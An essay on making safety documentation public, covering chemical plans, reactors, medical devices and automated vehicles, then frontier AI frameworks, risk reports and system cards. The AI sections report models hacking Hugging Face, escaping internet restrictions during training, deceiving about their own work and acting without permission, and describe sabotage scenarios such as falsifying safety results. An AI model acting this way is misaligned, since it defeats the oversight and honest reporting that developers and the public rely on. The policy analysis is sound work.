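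The argument for restriction rests mainly on how bad an attack could be. *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026) quotes a 2000 Justice Department assessment, which noted that more than 7,000 worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals each had over 1,000 people living within reach of the release. Injuring even a small proportion of them would have been one of the worst terrorist incidents in American history. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in 2026 that too much transparency helps terrorists, criminals and hostile states decide which infrastructure to attack.

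Chernila and Pacenza, writing for EDGI, reply that the assessment is out of date and that nobody has shown a link between publication and attacks. They cite work by Iaiani and colleagues, which found no terrorist event in North America's process industries since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. They also quote the EPA's admission that it knows of no new data connecting public access with more crime. Accidents, however, are frequent, and one tracker run by campaigners counted 66 chemical incidents in 2025 at sites that have to write these plans.

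The lack of attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the government has kept the most useful figures offline for most of that period, and we don't know what would have happened had they been online. Chernila and Pacenza also want the EPA either to restore full online access or to provide "irrefutable evidence" that the risk outweighs the benefit, a standard that no one could meet for an attack that hasn't happened. But they are right that a leak is far more likely than an attack, and that neighbours who have to make an appointment to read the plan are less likely to find out what to do about one. For the worst-case figures, the reading rooms seem a reasonable compromise between the risk of a rare catastrophe and the risk of a common accident. The case for hiding the rest of the plan is much weaker, since it would be less useful to an attacker.

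The dispute in 2026 is mostly about the rest of the plan. The EPA widened public access to the plans in 2017, withdrew some of the changes in 2019 and widened access again in 2024. People could look up the plans with an online tool until the agency removed it in April 2025. On 24 February 2026 the EPA (2026) proposed cutting back the 2024 rule, including its provisions on information. It said the change would preserve long-term access for community planning "while balancing site security concerns". It expected the reduced information duties to save companies $12.7 million a year, about 5% of the proposal's net savings and roughly $1,100 per site. According to The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks*, the proposal would remove or modify many of the provisions that make site information more public.

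The comment period on the proposal closed on 11 May. In July, EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still described the tool as offline while the agency evaluated it, and gave no date for a final rule. The reading rooms and the address search remained open, and people could request some information under the Freedom of Information Act.

Chernila and Pacenza describe how, when an explosion hit the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026, neighbours could not look up its plan online. They could have read it at a federal reading room, but an appointment several days later is too late for someone who can see the smoke. Local officials are already free to publish the two or three facts that person needs.

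### Does publication make authors less frank?

A common objection to publishing safety documents is that authors will write less honestly if they expect the public, journalists or a competitor's lawyers to read them. An engineer who would tell an inspector that a pump worries her might leave that out of a published document. If so, publishing a safety case could make it worse for the regulator.

Several American reactor companies raised a related complaint when the NRC changed its rules on returning confidential documents. They objected to the balancing test rather than to the change, because the test allows the NRC to publish a real trade secret. The NRC (2003) called this a fairly widespread concern among the comments and kept the test. But the companies were worried about competitors, and a company can want to keep its fuel recipe secret while being quite open about the fuel's defects.

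The rules give a company one way to tell the regulator less, which is to ask the NRC to return a document that it no longer wants considered. The company can't withdraw the document once the information forms part of the basis for a decision, such as granting a licence, or once somebody has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC also keeps any document for which it has refused secrecy.

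Secrecy hasn't made authors frank either. BAE hid the Nimrod's unresolved hazards from its customer, and Boeing played down MCAS in documents that the public would never see. Both companies wanted to satisfy the reader who had to approve their work. Publication adds more readers to worry about, but the need for approval was already the strongest reason to hold back. These two cases can't show that publication does no harm, since there is no published Nimrod safety case to compare with the unpublished one.

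Redaction answers part of the objection, because the author can tell the regulator everything and remove sensitive passages before publication. The engineer can write that the pump worries her. But embarrassment is not a ground for withholding under the American or European rules, so her sentence will probably be published unless it contains a trade secret or helps an attacker. An author who knows this may soften the sentence in the first draft. The regulator can reduce this temptation by requiring a list of known weaknesses, as the Swedish court did, because omitting one would then break a rule.

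Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, publishes the environment plans that companies write for oil and gas projects, but not the safety cases for their installations. This is probably because an oil spill affects fishing crews and coastal towns, while a fire on a platform mainly threatens the people who work there. The same company often writes both documents for the same regulator, so comparing them could test the objection that publication makes authors guarded. If it does, companies should admit fewer weaknesses in their environment plans than in their safety cases.

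That comparison would be rough, because an oil spill and a gas explosion raise different questions. A change in the rules allows a closer comparison. Until 2019 the public saw only a summary of each environment plan. Since then NOPSEMA has published the plans in full, except for a separate part for sensitive information. Someone could compare plans for similar wells from before and after the change by counting the uncertainties and past failures acknowledged in each. Outsiders would have trouble obtaining the older plans, but NOPSEMA has all of them on file.

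## Documents written separately for the public: medical products and automated vehicles

A patient about to receive an artificial hip is better served by a new text written for her that states the chance of needing a second operation than by a redacted copy of the manufacturer's technical file. European law requires such texts for many medical products, and companies that run automated vehicles publish some voluntarily.

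Writing a new document for the public avoids specialist language, but it also lets the author decide which risks to mention and how confident to sound. That is how the newspaper for Dessel's residents came to overstate the protection against groundwater.

### A summary that somebody outside the company checks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, covers everything from sticking plasters to heart valves. The manufacturer of an implant, or of any device in the highest risk class, must write a summary of safety and clinical performance. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to certify devices, checks the summary and puts it in a public database. Article 32, reproduced in Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 32*, lists what the summary has to cover:

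- what the device is, how it differs from earlier versions, and who should and should not receive it
- other ways of diagnosing or treating the condition
- the clinical evidence, and what the manufacturer is doing to follow up patients
- the residual risks, side effects, warnings and precautions
- the technical standards applied and the training that users need.

A company that sells artificial hip joints is unlikely to include a section on the alternatives to its product voluntarily, which is a good reason for the law to require one.

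MDCG's *Summary of safety and clinical performance* (2022), non-binding guidance from a group of national representatives, explains how to write such a summary. Every summary has a part for doctors and other professionals. Summaries for most implants, and for the highest-risk devices that patients use themselves, also need a part for patients. All the information should come from the technical documentation, the file that the manufacturer keeps on the device. The summary must include unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, and may not contain anything promotional.

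The most useful rules concern numbers. The author must quantify the residual risks and should state what period each figure covers and where it came from. If a figure is based partly on reported incidents, the author must allow for the many that nobody reported.

For example, a follow-up study of an artificial hip joint might find that 5 in every 100 patients needed another operation within ten years, with a fifth of the patients dropping out before the study ended. The professional part would give the rate of second operations, the study design and the drop-out rate. The patient part would give the same rate of second operations in everyday words, because only calling them "rare" would not be enough. It would also have a sentence each on how the manufacturer manages the risk and what to do if the hip starts to hurt. It could probably leave out the drop-out rate, although the guidance warns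 against misleading patients about the strength of the evidence by omission.

Before certifying a high-risk device, the notified body confirms that the draft summary is complete, accurate and consistent with the current file. It later checks significant updates against the manufacturer's regular safety report. This means someone outside the company has compared the public text with the full version, which was not required for the Dessel newspaper.

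The check has gaps. The notified body validates the summary in only one language, and the manufacturer is responsible for the translations. After an update, the manufacturer has 90 days to supply new translations, and the notified body then has 15 days to upload them. A patient in Lisbon may therefore read a translation that no outsider has compared with the file and that is more than three months behind the original. For some lower-risk implants, such as sutures, the notified body may publish a summary before validating it, provided the revision history shows that it has not yet been validated.

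If the manufacturer's file is false, the notified body cannot discover this by comparing the summary with it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap, unapproved silicone and hid this from the notified body that had certified its quality system. An accurate summary of the company's records would have contained the same false information.

Patients also can't trace the summary very far back into the evidence behind it. *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe*, a review of the evidence available when devices reach the market, notes that the data that manufacturers submit for certification stay confidential. The summary must identify the studies behind its conclusions, and some of those studies' reports are in the public database, where a surgeon might look them up. But the reasoning that connects the studies to the verdict on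 the device stays with the manufacturer and the notified body.

### A proposal to drop the separate check

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules. Manufacturers would have to write a summary only for devices whose technical documentation a notified body must assess, and the notified body would no longer validate the summary separately. The Commission reasons that the notified body already receives the draft summary with other papers. *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, a commentary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, calls the end of validation a key practical benefit and says that devices based on well-established technology would need no summary.

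The Commission has a real problem to solve, because notified bodies have been short of capacity for years and the EU has repeatedly postponed its deadlines to avoid shortages of devices. Checking the wording of a summary takes assessors' time away from the evidence about the device. However, the Nimrod case showed that people can receive a document without checking it. An assessor deciding whether an artificial hip is safe has little reason to notice that the patient part of the summary is more optimistic than the file, because the mistake does not affect the certificate.

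The proposal could also leave summaries out of date for longer. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices would update their safety reports, which usually prompt changes to the summary, every two years instead of every year. Validating only the patient part would be a better saving, because surgeons are more likely than most patients to spot an implausible figure.

BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents European medical societies, wants the reform to go the other way. It asked for full publication of clinical studies and evaluations, so that readers could trace the summary to its evidence. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* reports that the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal published more than 130 suggested amendments on 1 July 2026. The health committee adopted its position on 3 December. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării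 și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that committee members supported simplification but insisted on keeping patient safety standards. The proposal was not yet law then, so notified bodies still had to validate the summaries.

### Medicines: the regulator writes the short version

For medicines that it assesses centrally, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes a long assessment report and a short medicine overview. In the report, the agency's scientific committee goes through the evidence on quality, benefits and risks and explains its recommendation. The agency removes commercially confidential information before publishing the report. The overview is a few pages long and is available in each official EU language. It covers how the medicine works, the benefits found in studies, the risks and why the EU authorised it.

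The overview and the assessment report are on the same web page. A reader who finds the overview vague about a side effect can look for the trial in the assessment report. If some committee members disagreed with the recommendation, the report includes their reasons. For medical devices, the public can read the summary but not the notified body's assessment.

| Text | Author | Check before publication | Test on lay readers | What the public can read beneath it |
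|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device summary, patient part | Manufacturer | Notified body | Recommended | The professional part and some study reports |
| Medicine overview | EMA | EMA | Not compulsory | The assessment report |
| Package leaflet | Company | Medicines regulator | Compulsory | The assessment report, if EMA assessed the medicine |

EMA writes the overview, so the manufacturer can't slant it in favour of its own product. But the agency is summarising its own decision and may prefer to make it look straightforward. The main protection against this is the published assessment report. Few patients will read it, but a doctor, a journalist or a patients' organisation can compare it with the overview and complain.

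The leaflet patients find in the box covers how to take the medicine and what might go wrong, but not why the medicine deserved approval. It is still the most instructive of these texts, because the law requires companies to test it on readers.

### Readability scores and tested understanding

Researchers usually judge patient texts with a formula. The best known, Flesch reading ease, uses two averages:

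Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and higher scores mean easier texts. Related formulas convert similar counts into the years of American schooling a reader would need.

American makers of breast implants have to give patients a brochure and a checklist to go through with their surgeon. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Equitable Healthcare Access* scored 16 such documents from three manufacturers:

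| Documents | Flesch reading ease | School grade |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, on average | 43.2 | 13.1 |
| Mentor | 39.7 | 13.8 |
| Sientra | 47.1 | 11.8 |
| A checklist written with the help of ChatGPT | 76.6 | 6.9 |

Grade 13 is the first year of college. *Assessing Readability of FDA-Required Labeling for Breast Implants* (Powell, Krivanek and colleagues, 2023) reports that the American National Institutes of Health recommend a sixth- or seventh-grade reading level for such material. Even the most readable manufacturer's labeling was more than four grades above that level.

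Scores like these are good at identifying text that is plainly too hard, but they can't confirm that anyone has understood it. "The implant can leak" and "The implant can't leak" both have four words and five syllables, so both score 97. The formula would not have detected the exaggeration in the Dessel newspaper, and might have given it a better score, because leaving out conditions and exceptions makes sentences shorter. For the same reason, the score of 76.6 doesn't show that the ChatGPT checklist kept every risk in the originals.

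A readability formula also scores only running text, so Powell and colleagues removed the figures and tables from 11 brochures and seven checklists before scoring them. But a table is often the best way to present the chance of each complication, and the MDCG guidance recommends one for that reason.

Since 2005, companies in the EU have had to consult patients about their package leaflets, and a 2009 European Commission guideline describes a suitable test of understanding. About 20 people read the leaflet and answer questions on its most important points, such as what to do after missing a dose. For each question, 90% should be able to find the information, and 90% of those should show that they understand it. This means that 81% of readers, or about 16 out of 20, should both find and understand the information.

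This test is close to the lay reader's test from the first section, and one industry has used it routinely for two decades. The standard is modest, since a document can pass even if four people in 20 get each question wrong. The test also checks facts one at a time, so someone may know what to do about a missed dose without knowing how strong the evidence for the medicine is. A test for a safety case would also need questions about uncertainty, such as which assumption the authors were least sure of.

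Readability formulas and tests on patients can give different results. *Readability Analysis of the Package Leaflets for Biological Medicines* followed leaflets between 2007 and 2013 and found that their readability scores did not improve, although European rules and guidelines had changed. The study found no explanation. Companies may have improved the headings and layout, which help people find an answer but don't affect a formula's score. Or they may have written to pass the tests on patients and changed little else. The study recommends using formulas in parallel with tests on patients, which makes sense because a formula costs almost nothing and can be run on every draft.

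EU rules set readability standards for the patient leaflet but not for the longer description of a medicine that doctors use, according to *The Quality and Reliability of Information in the Summaries of Product Characteristics*. Regulators seem to assume that experts can cope with any text. Researchers have mostly checked whether the longer description is accurate and complete, and know very little about how doctors use it.

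The MDCG guidance only recommends testing the device summary on lay people, and it lets the manufacturer choose the method. Requiring the leaflet test instead, with the results attached to the summary, would be easy.

### Automated vehicles: the outline of a case

No American law requires anything like the device summary for passengers in driverless taxis. In 2017 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. It suggested twelve topics, including cybersecurity, crash protection and what the vehicle does when its driving system fails. Companies decide what to include, and NHTSA does not approve the result. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published its first self-assessment in October 2017.

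The list of topics resembles Article 32, but a device manufacturer has to give the residual risks, with figures, while a vehicle company can write a page on each of the twelve topics without stating how safe the vehicle is or what test result would have stopped the launch. The self-assessment describes the company's efforts, so readers can't dispute it as they could a claim about the vehicle's safety.

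Two companies have published more of the argument. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released its safety case framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five claims support it: the vehicle drives proficiently, copes with its own faults, improves continuously, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy company. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, which Waymo published in 2023, sets the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk and divides hazards into those arising from the system's design, its behaviour on the road and the running of the service.

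| Document | What a reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-assessment | How the company approaches each topic | A claim about how safe the vehicle is, and an argument for it |
| Aurora's framework | Which claims the company has to prove | The evidence, and which claims are still unproven |
| Waymo's framework | How the company defines acceptable risk and decides on a release | The full thresholds and evidence for a particular release |

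An engineer at another company can learn a lot from the frameworks about how to build a safety case, but a passenger can't use them to decide whether to ride, because their text would be the same whether the evidence was excellent or poor. Before its driverless launch in Texas in 2025, Aurora did tell investors what percentage of its safety case was complete. But a percentage doesn't show whether the unfinished part concerns something minor, such as the paint, or something critical, such as the brakes.

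Waymo partly fills the gap by publishing crash data that anyone can download and comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers. Outsiders can rework and dispute that comparison, which is more than any of the framework documents allow. But the data only cover the streets where Waymo already operates. When the company opens in a city with snow, residents would need the safety case's argument to understand why it expects the vehicles to cope.

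British guidance calls for something closer to a public safety case. Under the government's code of practice on trialling automated vehicles, organisations should write a detailed safety case before a trial and publish an abridged version. The code isn't law, so a firm that publishes a thin version, or none, commits no offence. In 2021 Oxbotica, an Oxford company since renamed Oxa, had the national standards body, BSI, assess the safety case for its trials against a published specification. This was a real outside check of the full case. Residents on the route could learn from it that experts were satisfied, but to find out what the experts were satisfied about, they had to rely on Oxbotica's own abridgement, which the assessment did not cover.

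### Waymo's permit documents

When the authority holds the full documents, an outsider can ask it for them. To operate driverless cars in California, Waymo had to apply to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and answer its questions. An unidentified person then requested the application and answers under the state's public records law. The department let Waymo black out what the company considered trade secrets and released the rest to the requester. When the requester objected to the redactions, the department told Waymo it would release the redacted passages unless a court stopped it.

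Waymo sued the department in January 2022. The disputed passages covered how the company would handle emergencies, what it would do if a car drove somewhere it shouldn't, and how the cars coped with San Francisco's tunnels and steep hills, the Los Angeles Times reported. They also included descriptions of crashes. Waymo argued that competitors could learn from its answers, and that companies would be less willing to invest in California if the state disclosed their secrets. In February the court granted a preliminary injunction, which stopped the department from releasing the passages.

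Waymo's concern about competitors was reasonable, because an answer to a regulator's question about steep hills may well reveal how the software works. But several of these subjects are also what a pedestrian or a fire crew would most want to know about. The dispute was only over whether to release each passage or keep it secret, and a separate public text could have been a third option. Waymo could have explained in a paragraph what a car does when it gets lost, without revealing how it detects the problem, and the department could have checked the paragraph against the original answer. Waymo does write public texts of this kind, such as its instructions for emergency crews, but nobody had the job of comparing them with the permit file.

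### Safety-case rules for vehicles in 2026

American rules are moving towards safety cases, though mostly for the regulator's benefit. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme in which companies would submit independent assessments of their safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed revised permit rules that would require applicants to supply one. The department could then read a connected argument instead of a set of answers, but companies would have a much larger document to protect from public records requests.

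The main provisions of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are not yet in force. Under the Act, a vehicle must be authorised before it may drive itself without a responsible human driver, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The law commissions, whose work led to the Act, recommended in 2022 that companies submit a safety case with their application. The government planned to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

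The Act makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold safety information from them. This is a stronger incentive to be honest with the regulator than anything in the American proposals, but it does not cover exaggerated claims in a leaflet for passengers. The detailed regulations could borrow from medicine and list what every public summary must contain, including the residual risk per million miles, the conditions in which the vehicle may not drive and the most doubtful assumption in the safety case. The authority would compare the summary with the full safety case before granting permission, and again after each major software update.

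Most of the full case would stay confidential, so passengers still couldn't trace a statement to its evidence. The company could at least print a reference number beside each statement to identify the matching claim in the full case. A cyclist who doubted the statement about night driving could then give the number to the authority, and an inspector would know which tests to review.

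## What frontier AI developers write and who may read it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use all four of the older arrangements. They publish general policies and a long report on each major model, redact parts of some reports, show internal records to a few chosen outsiders, and keep the rest private.

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | Decision it serves | What the public doesn't see |
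|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer | Staff, authorities, public | Which capabilities call for stronger safeguards | Detailed internal procedures |
| System card, or model card | Developer | Customers, researchers, public | Whether to use or trust a released model | Many test questions, scripts and raw results |
| Risk report | Anthropic | Public, outside reviewers, company leaders | Whether the overall risk from its models is acceptable | Redacted passages and most supporting records |
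| Internal safety case | Staff responsible for the work | Senior managers, a few outside assessors | Whether a training run or deployment may go ahead | Usually the whole document |
| Incident report | Developer or outside investigators | Affected organisations, other developers, public | Which safeguards to change | Most internal records |

A safety framework is a policy rather than a safety case, because it covers future models and makes no claim about a particular one. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development.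 According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

OpenAI has a second framework, written mainly to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). An engineer and a regulator may therefore start from different documents, although one derives from the other.

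Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, a response plan goes to bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council for approval, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The company also reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. The public gets a model card and, for some models, a separate report on the framework's tests.

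Incident reports are the least regular of these documents. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records related to the attack. Such records can show which assumption in a safety argument failed. Before release, developers can only use tests to try to predict this.

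### Anthropic's pilot report and METR's review

Anthropic's risk reports grew out of a requirement in its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy to write an "affirmative case" for sufficiently capable models. The case would identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic did not yet have to write one in October 2025, but as practice it published a pilot report on sabotage risk that focused on its model Claude Opus 4.

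Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model helping with safety research might falsify a result so that a dangerous successor passes its tests. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. It cited tests of the model's goals and limits on the model's abilities and opportunities, then went through specific ways sabotage might happen.

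The pilot report is closer to a safety case than a system card is. A system card may contain hundreds of test results without drawing an overall conclusion from them. The pilot report started from an overall conclusion about risk and explained why the evidence supported it, so a critic could accept a test result and still dispute what Anthropic inferred from it.

METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, based its review partly on material that Anthropic left out of the public version. METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but disagreed with some of the reasoning and evidence. Anthropic also published a review by an internal team that specialises in challenging the company's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend.

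A short public version of a safety case needs to include a reviewer's objections as well as the verdict. A reader who learned only that METR had agreed would miss the more useful part of its review. For example, an author might argue that a model is safe because it has no harmful goals, while a reviewer thinks it is safe because it is too weak to do much damage. Both conclude that the current model is safe, but the reviewer's reason would not hold for a more capable one.

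METR could judge whether a removed passage mattered to the argument without publishing it, much as an engineer at an American reactor hearing can inspect a withheld temperature on residents' behalf. A public reader can't check METR's judgement, but it is more believable than the author's assurance alone because METR is an outsider with a reputation to protect.

### Regular risk reports under the 2026 policy

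In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which requires regular risk reports. Anthropic aims to publish one every three to six months. Each report should cover the threats Anthropic considers, the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and a review of past decisions. Anthropic also promises to say openly when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to the danger that competitors' models already create. This matters to the public, who may care more about the total risk than about one company's share of it.

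The risk reports do not replace the system cards or the tests that accompany each release. Anthropic has to explain what has changed since the last risk report when it releases a new model, and within 30 days of realising that a model it uses only internally calls for such a comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the policy, points out that new models arrive about every two months. If reports came out in January and July, a reader in June might have to combine the January report with two updates to work out the current argument. Engineers at Dessel face the same inconvenience when an approved change is not yet in the safety report.

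Anthropic's policy requires external review only in certain circumstances, although the company says it will work towards making comprehensive public review normal practice. An external reviewer would read the risk report with little or nothing removed and publish an assessment. Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic would ever not want such a review, since a risk report need not coincide with a release and doesn't by itself stop one. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has responded to this kind of criticism by saying that external reviews are experimental and the stakes are high. That is a good reason to start with pilots, but it becomes weaker as more reviews are completed.

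Version 3.0 also changed what the public can hold Anthropic to. The earlier policy tied levels of capability to levels of protection, so an outsider could ask whether a model had reached a level and whether the matching protections were in place. Now Anthropic has to make a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. Rules are easier for outsiders to check than safety cases, as Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024.

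Mowshowitz thinks the change leaves almost no binding commitments, because Anthropic both makes the argument and decides whether it is good. He writes that a company can always convince itself if doing so is important enough to it. This is close to Leveson's objection about confirmation bias, with the added problem that no authority has to accept the argument. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with giving its chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (which helps choose the board) a chance to veto large advances in capability, but he finds nothing that the policy requires before an ordinary release.

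According to Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky argues that the new policy still pushes the company to reduce risks, provides a place to test new practices and helps people reach a common understanding of the dangers. The risk reports serve the last purpose well. A fixed level can become obsolete when nobody knows how to measure whether a model has reached it, and a developer making an argument can at least admit that. But Anthropic may publish a report after a release, so it is harder to see how the reports put much pressure on the decision to release.

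### One claim in a system card

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company has since released more capable models, but outsiders can follow the reasoning behind one claim in this card further than usual. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not, mainly because none of 16 surveyed employees believed that improved tools could make it a "drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher" within three months.

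The published policy defines the capability, and the card reports the results of a set of automated tests for it. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of these tests that Anthropic no longer considered them useful for ruling the capability out, so the conclusion depends mainly on the survey.

Anthropic reached the count of zero after following up on the employees' first answers, in which two of the 16 said that the model could already replace such a researcher and three thought it likely within three months. Some of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had an easier or different standard in mind, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

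Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the follow-up in the card, since a less candid author would have reported only the zero. But the follow-up could change the result in only one direction. Anthropic described no similar conversations with the other 11 employees, one of whom might also have misread the question. Public readers can't see the individual answers or what the company said to the five.

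| Reader | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Mostly fails | The three-month allowance is an explicit assumption, but the card has no index of which claims depend on it |
| Regulator | Fails on the card alone | A regulator would need the answers and a chance to question the employees |
| Lay reader | Partly passes | The claim is understandable, and Anthropic warns that such judgements will become more ambiguous, but the passage is deep in a card of about 200 pages |

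These are judgements about the text, since no one gave the card to readers of each kind and questioned them. The engineer's result is also a little unfair, because Anthropic wrote the card to accompany a release and its engineers have internal records the public has never seen. They may be able to trace a change without the card.

Publishing more numbers doesn't necessarily help a regulator. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on how well its successive models predict text, as a possible common measure of progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch, that the figures came from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that such figures are hard to compare between companies. The figures also don't reflect improvements from techniques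 such as step-by-step reasoning. A regulator who wanted to use them to set a capability threshold would need at least the text and code used to produce them.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Developers publish a system card when a model is ready for customers, but a model can do damage before then. The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was testing. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model got past restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

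On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of this kind continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet be as rigorous as the aviation or nuclear industries, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour.

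The admission is useful because readers might otherwise assume that everything OpenAI calls a safety case meets the older standard. But the comparison makes aviation look slightly better than it is, as the 737 MAX showed.

The technical guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. The operational guidelines cover the argument and the people who approve it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists their subjects, including dissents, approvals, audits, accountability, the completeness of the residual risks and what to do as incidents become more serious. OpenAI also calls for investigations of incidents and public disclosure afterwards.

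OpenAI suggests gathering dissents through pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a run has gone badly and explain why. This gives somebody the task of attacking the argument, which Kelly thought too few organisations could do. It should also produce a list of weaknesses that a later investigator can compare with what happened. An outside reader would learn more from that list than from most of the safety case, but it is the part a company would be most reluctant to publish.

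According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect both.

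Separate vetoes are safer than a single approval because any one sceptic can stop a run. However, all three veto holders work for the company, and two of them lead research. The head of safety is the most likely to object, so that person's independence matters most. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's then head of safety was leaving in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. A merger can bring safety staff into decisions earlier, but it can also make the person who can veto a run report to someone who wants it to continue.

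Safety cases for many military aircraft were left to consultants, which is less likely when a manager has to answer for the case in a performance review. But performance reviews have a similar drawback, because the manager may be tempted to understate hazards so that none appear unresolved. OpenAI could reduce that temptation by judging managers partly on the weaknesses they report.

Mowshowitz would also give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto, so that no single level of management holds that power alone. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He calls the guidelines a good list, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A developer could follow every guideline and still miss a danger that nobody had thought to list.

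### From training to release

The September guidelines leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express noted. In November the company described the whole sequence in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into three stages:

- During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed environments.
- During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work.
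- During external deployment, the model becomes available to other people and organisations.

At each stage, OpenAI evaluates both the model and the safeguards, and the model needs a safety review to advance. The safety argument has to change as the model advances. In research, OpenAI is less sure of the model's behaviour and relies more on containment and monitoring. Once employees use the model with wider access, the argument depends more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding systems.

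Suppose a safety case for research use includes the claim that a model can't reach the live internet. If an employee later uses the model for work with internet access, that claim no longer holds, even if nobody has altered the model. Good traceability would let a reviewer of the new use find every conclusion that depended on the claim and ask what now supports it. Otherwise, the reviewer might accept old test results because they are about the same model.

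OpenAI is less specific about who checks these reviews. The Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a board committee may oversee them. An outsider can't tell which decisions go to either body, or whether the managers who can veto a training run have the same power over an employee's use of the model. The April 2025 framework was clearer because it distinguished the group that recommends from the leaders who decide and the committee that oversees them.

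Safety cases have also become part of engineers' daily work. At OpenAI, every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), an article about the system the company uses to track and stop such jobs. This is a strong point in favour of the requirement, since few of the people who maintained the Nimrod knew it had a safety case. But the link only shows that somebody has approved a case, and an engineer still has to find out whether a new version of the job falls outside it.

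In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. The model also pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. The public learned this from a newspaper, because developers normally publish a system card only for a model they release. Yet other engineers and regulators would learn more about how reviewers judge evidence from a safety case that failed than from another that passed.

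As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a complete safety case for any training run. Its public guidelines describe what such a case should cover, as Aurora's framework does for driverless trucks, and also who should approve it. But the public can't read the claims about a particular run, the evidence for them or the objections that reviewers raised.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

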